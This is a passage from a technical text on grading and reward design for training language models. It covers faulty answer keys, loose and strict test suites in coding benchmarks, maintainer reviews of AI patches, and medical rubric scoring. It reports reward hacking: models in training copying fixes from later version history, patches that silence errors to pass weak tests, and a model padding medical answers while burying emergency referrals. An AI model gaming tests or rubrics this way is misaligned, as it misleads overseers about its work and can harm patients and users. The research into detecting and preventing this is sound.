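Every grader in this section depends on the key being right. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test. They also cite a rate of about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps from mathematical solutions. Keys can also be incomplete, for instance when a question has two acceptable answers and the key lists only one.

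If the key is wrong and no attempt matches it, the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key does harm when the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts are right and one matches the key. The wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each right one gets −0.38, so training pushes the model away from the right answer, which it already knew.

Outdated keys are especially likely to reinforce wrong answers, because those answers used to be right. In 2017 American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, which had required courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Companies also restate past results. Older training text probably contains the old answer many times, so a model trained on it will produce that answer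 often enough for an outdated key to reinforce it.

The simplest protection is to put the date and jurisdiction in the question, for example "under federal law as of January 1, 2024", so that the answer stays right when the law changes. Designers should also record the source of each key and check the affected keys when a source changes. To find keys that were wrong from the start, an expert can review the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. Xu and colleagues found three wrong keys while using two models to recheck rejected answers. Formulas that correct for a known error rate can't replace checking the keys. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such formulas failed when the wrong keys matched the model's own mistakes, and only rechecking the keys helped.

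A judge model has its own knowledge of the subject, which can lead it to depart from the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges that do this. Such a judge may accept a right answer that a wrong key would reject, but it may also reject a right answer that matches an updated key. Designers can test for this by deliberately altering some keys and counting how often the judge's verdict follows the altered key.

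## Code: grading by running tests

Two programmers can fix the same bug with completely different code, so comparing a patch with a reference solution is of little use for grading it. The grader instead runs tests on the patched program, which lets it accept fixes that nobody anticipated. But the grades depend on the tests, and most training tasks use tests that programmers wrote for another purpose.

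### How a repair becomes a training task

Open-source projects keep a public record of their fixes. A user describes a problem in an "issue". Someone proposes a change in a "pull request", usually with a few tests for the new behavior, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Dataset builders collect thousands of these records and turn each one into a task. The model reads the issue, the merged change serves as the reference fix, and the test suite determines the score.

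SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks from 12 Python projects, set the pattern for grading code by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after, so it catches patches that break something else. The model gets the issue and the original code but not the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

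Before accepting a task, builders normally check that its test suite fails on the original code and passes with the reference fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 21,099 tasks from three public datasets and dropped 3,238. In 1,652 of those, the reference fix didn't pass the task's own tests.

The check is worth doing, but it tries only two patches, an empty one and the reference fix, while a model in training will write thousands of others. A test suite can fail the empty patch, pass the reference fix, and still pass most of the wrong patches a model might write. The programmer who wrote the tests already had the fix and wanted to confirm that it worked, so they had no reason to think about wrong fixes.

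### Loose suites and strict suites

A test suite is loose if it accepts wrong fixes and strict if it rejects correct ones. Liu and colleagues give examples of both among suites that had passed the two-run check.

One of the loose suites comes from Pillow, an image-processing library. A user reported that the function for inverting an image crashed on pure black-and-white images instead of flipping every pixel. The only test for the fix calls the function on such an image but doesn't check the result. A patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward, as did one that returned the wrong type of image.

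One strict test suite belongs to a tool that manages Linux machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user reported that the tool's help text left out an option. The programmer who fixed this also made the function `usage()` return the help text as a string, and the only graded test checks for the option in that string. A patch that only adds the missing line to the printed text gives the user what they asked for, but it scores zero because `usage()` returns nothing.

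These suites mislead training in different ways. If some attempts at the Pillow task return the image unchanged and the rest still crash, GRPO reinforces the ones that return it unchanged. A model can exploit this weakness in many tasks by silencing an error without fixing its cause. On the `usage()` task, all eight attempts will probably just print the text, so they all score zero and the model learns nothing. If one of them happens to return a string, training favors it over seven good patches, much as it would with a wrong answer key.

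Sometimes the tests are reasonable but the issue leaves out something they check. In Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, a user complained that the program deleted existing files when a custom script failed. The tests also required the program to keep the files when it couldn't fill in a template. A user would want that too, so the auditors added the requirement to the issue and kept the task. They didn't do the same for the `usage()` task, because telling the model which function must return a string would have it copy someone's implementation rather than fix a bug.

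### The Arctic-SWE audit

After the two-run check, Liu and colleagues had 17,861 tasks left. For each task, they gave the issue, the reference fix, the tests and a working copy of the project to an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The agent wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone, such as a fix that covers only the reported case, and correct patches that differed from the reference fix. It then scored both kinds with the program that computes the reward in training. The tests were too loose if a wrong patch got full marks and too strict if a correct one got zero.

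| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests aimed at something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix doesn't fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Errors in the audit itself | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept, issue unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept, issue rewritten | 1,233 | 6.9% |

Only 7,500 tasks survived, or 42% of those that had passed the usual check.

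The scores in this audit come from running code, but a language model decided which patches were wrong, and nobody independently repeated its tests. Even if a wrong patch passes, a model in training might not find it. But the agent may have missed shortcuts in suites it cleared, so the true share of loose suites could be higher than 30%.

In the Scale-SWE dataset, a model wrote each issue from the tests, so the issues rarely left out anything the tests required. Only 11.8% of its surviving tasks needed a new issue, compared with 26.6% for another dataset, SWE-rebench V2. But Scale-SWE also had the highest share of loose test suites, at 35.5%, because matching the issue to the tests does not stop a wrong patch from passing. Earlier quality filters also missed this problem, because they mostly looked for tests that demanded too much.

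### What stronger tests do to training

The audit matters more if loose tests affect what a model learns as well as inflating its training score. Liu and colleagues checked for this effect in two experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model.

They first compared training on the 7,500 surviving tasks with training on 7,500 others, nearly all of which the audit had rejected. The model trained on the surviving tasks did better at all five checkpoints they compared. This result supports the audit as a whole, but the two sets differ in several ways, including their bugs, so the experiment can't show how much the tests mattered.

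The second experiment changed only the tests. An agent strengthened the loose suites, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behavior. The reference fix still had to pass and the original code still had to fail. The agent succeeded on 4,909 of the 5,351 suites. One of the small repairs replaced `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)` with a comparison against the exact expected list. The original assertion passed for any list that wasn't empty, because Python treats the second argument as an error message, not as the expected length.

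The researchers then trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. They evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks neither copy had trained on. The copy trained with the strengthened tests scored higher at every matched checkpoint. It scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

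The better model had scored lower during training, so choosing between the two by training score would have meant picking the worse one. By step 250, the better model had solved 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 40.9% for the copy with the original tests.

Most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single training run, and SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show which bad habits the loose tests taught. It is still good evidence that loose test suites harm the model being trained as well as the measurement of its performance.

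Strengthening the tests can't help when the model copies a correct fix, because no test of the code's behavior would reject it. Many task environments include the project's full version history, including the later changes that contain the real fix. In one training run without a safeguard, the share of attempts that searched this later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues therefore deleted the later history and blocked network access. They also withheld the program that runs the tests until grading, which also keeps a model from altering it.

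### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

The same flaws remain in benchmarks that people have reviewed by hand. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged others to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't include. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests checked all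 three fixes, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the hard tasks the auditors chose. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, even if all the others are fine.

The audit also found that every leading model it examined had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. Strict tests make this worse because a model can pass them by remembering details that the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Using strict tests as a reward would reinforce this kind of recall.

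OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But it also estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks.

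Most of the defects were of four types:

- Tests that enforce implementation details missing from the prompt.
- Prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Tests that cover too little of the feature, so incomplete fixes pass.
- Prompts that point the model toward the wrong behavior.

The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 30% of test suites that the Arctic-SWE audit found to be loose. The datasets differ, but the method probably explains part of the gap. Someone reading a test can easily notice that it requires a strange function name, but it is harder to see which wrong patches the test would let through without writing one and running it.

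### How many verdicts are wrong

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated wrong patches and ran them for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their system first finds the lines of code that a fix affects and writes tests for any that the existing suite doesn't run. A language model then makes subtly wrong versions of the reference fix that still pass the tests, and the system writes more tests to reject them.

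The researchers ran the stronger test suites on 11,041 patches from 30 top-ranked coding systems. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184, or about one in five, failed the new ones. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found logic errors in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Results were similar on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks but apparently not better tests: scores there fell by 16.5 points on average.

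Strengthening the tests can make them too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details specific to the reference fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. People can also disagree about how strict a test should be. One task was to make the database client in Django, a web framework, pass the password through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches passed that would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but a maintainer might object that nobody had asked for numeric passwords to work.

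It is harder to prove that a test suite is too strict than too loose, because a wrong patch that passes shows the suite is loose, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models from different companies compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that a reasonable fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict suites and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

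A model then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions. This time, 61% passed. Some of those patches were surely wrong, since looser tests also let more wrong patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that were correct.

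Accepting wrong code raises a benchmark score and rejecting correct code lowers it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the systems that Yu and colleagues examined by an average of 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that loosening the strict tests would raise a typical leading system's score by up to 9 points. The errors don't cancel in training, because each wrong verdict misdirects a separate update.

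### METR's maintainer study

Even a suite without these errors would check only how the code behaves, but maintainers also have to keep working with it. In a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

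The maintainers looked only at changes that had passed the tests. They reviewed each one on GitHub as they would any pull request, without being told who or what had written it. They either accepted the change or requested revisions, and if they turned it down, they gave their main reason. METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also slipped in 47 human-written fixes that the same projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, and METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its work on 25%. Its adjusted merge rate is 25%/0.68, or about 37%, 23 points below its test score.

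The actual gap, averaged over the five models, was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment it was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Across the three projects, the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The study had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, so it is hard to separate those projects' standards from one person's.

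METR sorted the rejections by seriousness. Some changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures passed the tests without solving the reported problem at all, so part of the gap comes from test suites that check too little.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Its test score rose, but the maintainers wouldn't have merged most of the additional changes that passed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

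METR checked whether the result depended on maintainers rejecting changes over minor problems. When it counted a change as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were still about half of those from the tests. It also asked maintainers about 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with the many strict test suites that Aggarwal and Hu found in the same benchmark. METR's sample was small and not random, so it may have missed those suites. If so, maintainers would have accepted some of the work that METR counted as rejected, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

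The study has other limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers had no automatic checks, and they could have recognized some of the human fixes. They also ignored missing tests, which favored the models. Merge rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this evidence weak because the result depends on which models are included.

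The single attempt is less of a problem for someone building a reward, because training usually scores a finished submission that no reviewer has commented on, which is close to what METR's maintainers judged. The age of the models matters more, since the newest was from late 2025.

### Evidence from newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Programs check some of these criteria and a language model checks the rest. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

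In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. No maintainer reviewed the patches, so these aren't merge rates. Because the tasks are also meant to be difficult, the scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

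*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes made by AI and merged into real projects, and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes, and little about them at the time of merging predicted which ones would need it. So human review misses problems too, and a maintainer's approval is a better measure of quality than a passing test, but still an imperfect one.

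*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at merged AI changes meant to improve software speed, one of the easier qualities to measure. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. In 14 of the 30, generated tests found a change in behavior that the description didn't mention.

### What tests settle and what needs review

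A good suite settles whether the code does the right thing on the inputs it tries, and whether the behavior it covers still works. These are large parts of a programmer's job, and no reviewer can check them as quickly or consistently. In an earlier review of AI-written changes, METR (2025) looked for missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and other problems with code quality. Hidden tests measure only the first of these. Programs can help with some of the others:

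| Quality | What a program can check | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Formatting, naming rules, type errors | Whether another programmer will understand the code |
| Maintenance | Whether the model's own tests fail on the unrepaired code | Whether the next change will be harder to make |
| Scope | Which files changed, and by how many lines | Whether the extra changes were needed |
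| Security | Known attacks and known unsafe patterns | What an attacker could do that nobody has listed |

Checking the model's own tests takes little effort and catches a common fault. A test for a repair should fail on the unrepaired code; otherwise, passing it afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked. Lu and colleagues run every such test on the original code and require it to fail. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests accompanying merged speed improvements passed on the unimproved code in 17 of 28 cases.

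Much of maintainability depends on how code handles future changes, which no test of the present program can measure. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. The patch failed because the maintainer had made it an essential requirement that the whole warning go through the function.

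Scope is easier to check, because a program can reject a patch that touches forbidden files or changes too many lines. These limits need to be somewhat loose, because a model that must keep its patch under 30 lines may leave out error handling, and some bugs need a large repair. FrontierCode therefore adds a language model to judge whether the changes belong where they are.

A passing test suite offers the least reassurance about security. Ordinary tests use inputs that a cooperative user would supply, while an attacker looks for inputs the programmer forgot to handle. Yu and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may lack input validation or error handling. A designer can add tests for known attacks, but passing them shows only that those attacks fail. Somebody who knows the system still has to read any patch that handles passwords, payments or files from strangers.

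## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

Graders usually score treatment plans and contract reviews against a rubric, because nobody can test these by running them like code. Most of the effort goes into writing the criteria, but the formula that combines the judge's marks can determine which of two answers gets the higher reward.

### A rubric worked through

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) to correct the whole deficit. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause complications.

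A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria. The table below shows shortened versions and applies them to two invented answers. The full-dose answer works through the formula, discusses the patient's test results, calls for careful treatment, and then recommends giving all 780 mEq. The short answer says only to give about 150 mEq over four hours, because a faster correction could cause complications.

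| Criterion | Label | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows each step to 780 mEq, then reduces the dose | Important | 3 | Not met | Not met |
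| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Says the results indicate severe acidosis that needs caution | Optional | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | Met | Not met |

The usual formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the most points an answer could earn:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

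Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Both answers score 9/22, or 0.41, although following one of them would give the patient five times the recommended dose.

Some criteria are very easy to meet, which is part of the problem. The full-dose answer earns 3 points for including figures given in the question, most of which the formula doesn't use. The dosing criterion is much better because it names the dose, so a judge model with little medical knowledge can still mark it correctly. *Rubrics as Rewards* recommends making every criterion self-contained in this way. It also recommends that rubrics draw on expert knowledge, cover every quality that matters, and give correctness more weight than style.

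The pitfall shows how easily a criterion can reward the mistake it was meant to penalize. For the weighted sums used in training, the researchers replaced the numbers above with one weight per label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls count positively because they are supposed to describe good behavior, such as "The response avoids misinformation", but this one describes the mistake. A judge that applies it literally gives the full-dose answer 0.9 for leaving out the warning, and that answer wins by 0.55 to 0.32. If the judge infers the intended meaning, the short answer wins by 0.49 to 0.38. Designers can catch this error by grading an answer that makes the mistake and checking that its score goes down.

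### Rubrics from reference answers

Physician-written rubrics are scarce and expensive, so the project had language models write them. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about as many science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

One study compared two ways of turning a rubric into a score. Explicit aggregation takes a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to tune the weights in implicit aggregation, because the judge decides how much each criterion matters, but it is harder to see why an answer got its score.

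Implicit aggregation did best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The paper reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over training on a judge's single rating without a rubric. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than using one generic list of criteria for all of them.

The 31% overstates what the rubric format contributes, because the rubrics came from reference answers that the plain judge never saw. A second experiment helps to separate the two effects. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

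| | Single rating, no rubric | Rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the rubric column, the reference answer went to the model that wrote the rubric. A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points alone, and together they added twelve. Rubrics should therefore add less than the headline figure suggests when good reference answers are already available. Physician-written rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as model-written rubrics written with a reference answer.

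The weights mattered little. Rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% for the full rubrics, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Rubrics apparently made the same way scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so a gap of a point or two is probably noise. The researchers suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because language models are bad at writing them. A useful pitfall has to anticipate a mistake that the model in training will make.

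GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly rather than better answers. This is less of a concern for the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, because those questions have an answer key.

Rubrics also helped judges tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers took answers that practitioners had approved and made a deliberately worse version of each. Judges of every size preferred the original more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

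### Eight faults in rubrics

A better score after training suggests that a collection of rubrics works on average, but it doesn't show which rubrics are bad. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined the rubrics themselves. Three experts read 85 rubrics from five collections covering general instructions, programming, creative writing and research. They revised a list of faults over four rounds, until new rubrics stopped adding to it. The final list has eight faults. The last two columns give the share of rubrics with each fault.

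| Fault | What is wrong | Example | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one mark | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a check without supplying the facts | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no totals given | 42% | 47% |
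| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly narrow | Academic citations in a haiku | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | Omits something the prompt requires | The prompt asks for a subject line, and the rubric checks only tone and grammar | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | Gives top marks for padding | At least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Scores good and bad answers alike | "Helpful" and "appropriate tone" for a database query | 21% | 40% |
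| Redundant | Rewards the same thing more than once | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" | 26% | 23% |

People tend to write criteria that are specific but too narrow, while models cover a lot in vague terms. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest having a model draft the rubric and an expert make it more precise. The percentages come from at most a few dozen rubrics of each kind. The experts also had to use some judgment, and they agreed on 87% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64.

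A reviewer can spot some of these faults from the wording of a criterion, but not a missing criterion. To find one, the reviewer has to list everything the prompt requires before looking at the rubric, then check that each item has a criterion. To test whether a rubric is hackable, the reviewer should try to imagine a poor answer that would get full marks.

Hackable rubrics matter most in training, and models are bad at spotting them. In the main test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each looked for faults in 50 new rubrics, and neither correctly identified any of the four that people had labeled hackable. One hackable rubric, for a request to save contacts from a JSON file in a database, rewarded step-by-step guidance, explanations and accessibility for beginners, but never required the code to work. A model reviewer flagged the rubric as vague and incomplete, but didn't point out that a polished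 explanation of broken code could earn full marks.

### Splitting bundled criteria

The faults might be harmless if they rarely changed a score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tested bundling, one of these faults, on three medical benchmarks. The main benchmark was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria.

Many of its criteria require "at least one of" or "all of" several things. Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria that shared the original points equally, then had the same grader mark the same answers again. If a 6-point criterion requires at least one of three warnings, an answer that gives one earns 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion requires all three, an answer that gives two earns 0 points before the split and 4 after.

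Splitting the two kinds of bundle moved scores in opposite directions, as predicted. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded them. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. If the grader had simply become stricter between the two runs, scores would have fallen for both kinds.

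The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' average scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and left their ranking unchanged. On LiveMedBench, a larger set of medical cases, the effect was below one point even on the affected cases. On MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose, because 53% of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. An answer that makes one of three listed mistakes loses all the points when the criterion is bundled, but only a third of them after it is split.

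This is somewhat reassuring for ranking models but not for training them, because a single bundled criterion can change which answer in a GRPO group gets the positive advantage.

Dixit and Hosseini also had five models check HealthBench Professional for all the faults RIFT lists, and the models often disagreed. The share of criteria they flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, depending on the model. The share of conversations' rubrics they rated low in signal ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%, and the share they rated hackable from 1.6% to 41.9%. Average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. Models agreed far more about whether an answer met a criterion, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

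A majority of the five models considered 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or rigid. No physician checked these labels, and some of the flagged criteria may be sound. For example, a criterion might reward telling a patient with chest pain whether to call an ambulance, which a good doctor would do even if the patient didn't ask. A designer can find bundled criteria that use set phrases such as "at least one of" by searching the text, without a judge model. One of the models flagged only about a quarter of the HealthBench Professional criteria that used such phrases.

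The paper recommends splitting bundled requirements into separate criteria, which is sensible when each part has value on its own. But it also acknowledges that the physician may have meant "at least one of" the parts. If one good reason is enough to avoid a drug, splitting the criterion rewards the model for listing as many reasons as it can.

### How minor criteria outweigh a critical one

Another problem with separate criteria is that, in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing one by meeting others. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points to one critical criterion, such as telling the patient to go to the emergency room, and 2 points to each of ten minor criteria. An answer that misses the critical criterion can still score 20 out of 25.

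Answer A meets the critical criterion and three minor ones, and scores (5 + 6)/25 = 0.44. Answer B misses the critical criterion but meets nine minor ones, and scores 18/25 = 0.72. If a GRPO group contained four copies of each, every copy of B would get an advantage of +1 and every copy of A would get −1. Training would push the model toward answers that meet most of the minor criteria but leave out the emergency room.

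One remedy is to put the criteria in groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets everything in it. Suppose the first group holds the critical criterion and two minor ones, for 9 points, and the other eight minor criteria form two groups of four, for 8 points each:

| Answer | Critical criterion | Minor criteria met | Weighted sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | 3 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
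| B | Missed | 9 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| C | Missed | 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Answer A now beats B, but only because of how the criteria are grouped. The three minor criteria that A meets include both in the first group, and the one that B misses is in a group of four. If B had missed one in the first group instead, it would have completed the other two groups, scored 0.64 and beaten A. Answer C scores 0.64 either way, so it still beats A even though it doesn't send the patient to the emergency room.

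A stricter rule gives zero to any answer that misses the critical criterion, as FrontierCode does for a maintainer's essential requirements. But if all eight answers in a group miss it, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The designer could instead raise the critical weight above 20, the total for the minor criteria. An answer that meets the critical criterion then always outscores one that misses it, and the minor criteria still separate answers that are equal on it. But one wrong verdict from the judge on the critical criterion then changes the score by more than half of the maximum.

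### The ProRubric experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether models exploit this weakness during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, using rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria and a weighted sum as the reward. They then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

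Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Another reply did not advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. A designer can run this test on any rubric with a few hundred judge calls.

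The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of the clinical task, such as ruling out emergencies. The score is

R = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

where W is the total weight of a group, ignoring minus signs, and g is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group and avoids every penalty. Meeting one criterion is therefore worth more when the model is likely to meet the rest of its group. In the example above, always meeting a minor criterion instead of never meeting it adds 0.08 to the weighted sum. In a group of four, it adds 0.04 on average if the model meets each of the other three half the time, and 0.23 if it meets each of them 90% of the time (assuming that these chances are independent).

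ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. With these rubrics, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. Both scores are better than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

ProRubric changes several things at once, so the researchers also trained models with other rewards. Results for trained models are averages over three runs, and differences of two or three points are within the usual variation between runs.

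| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
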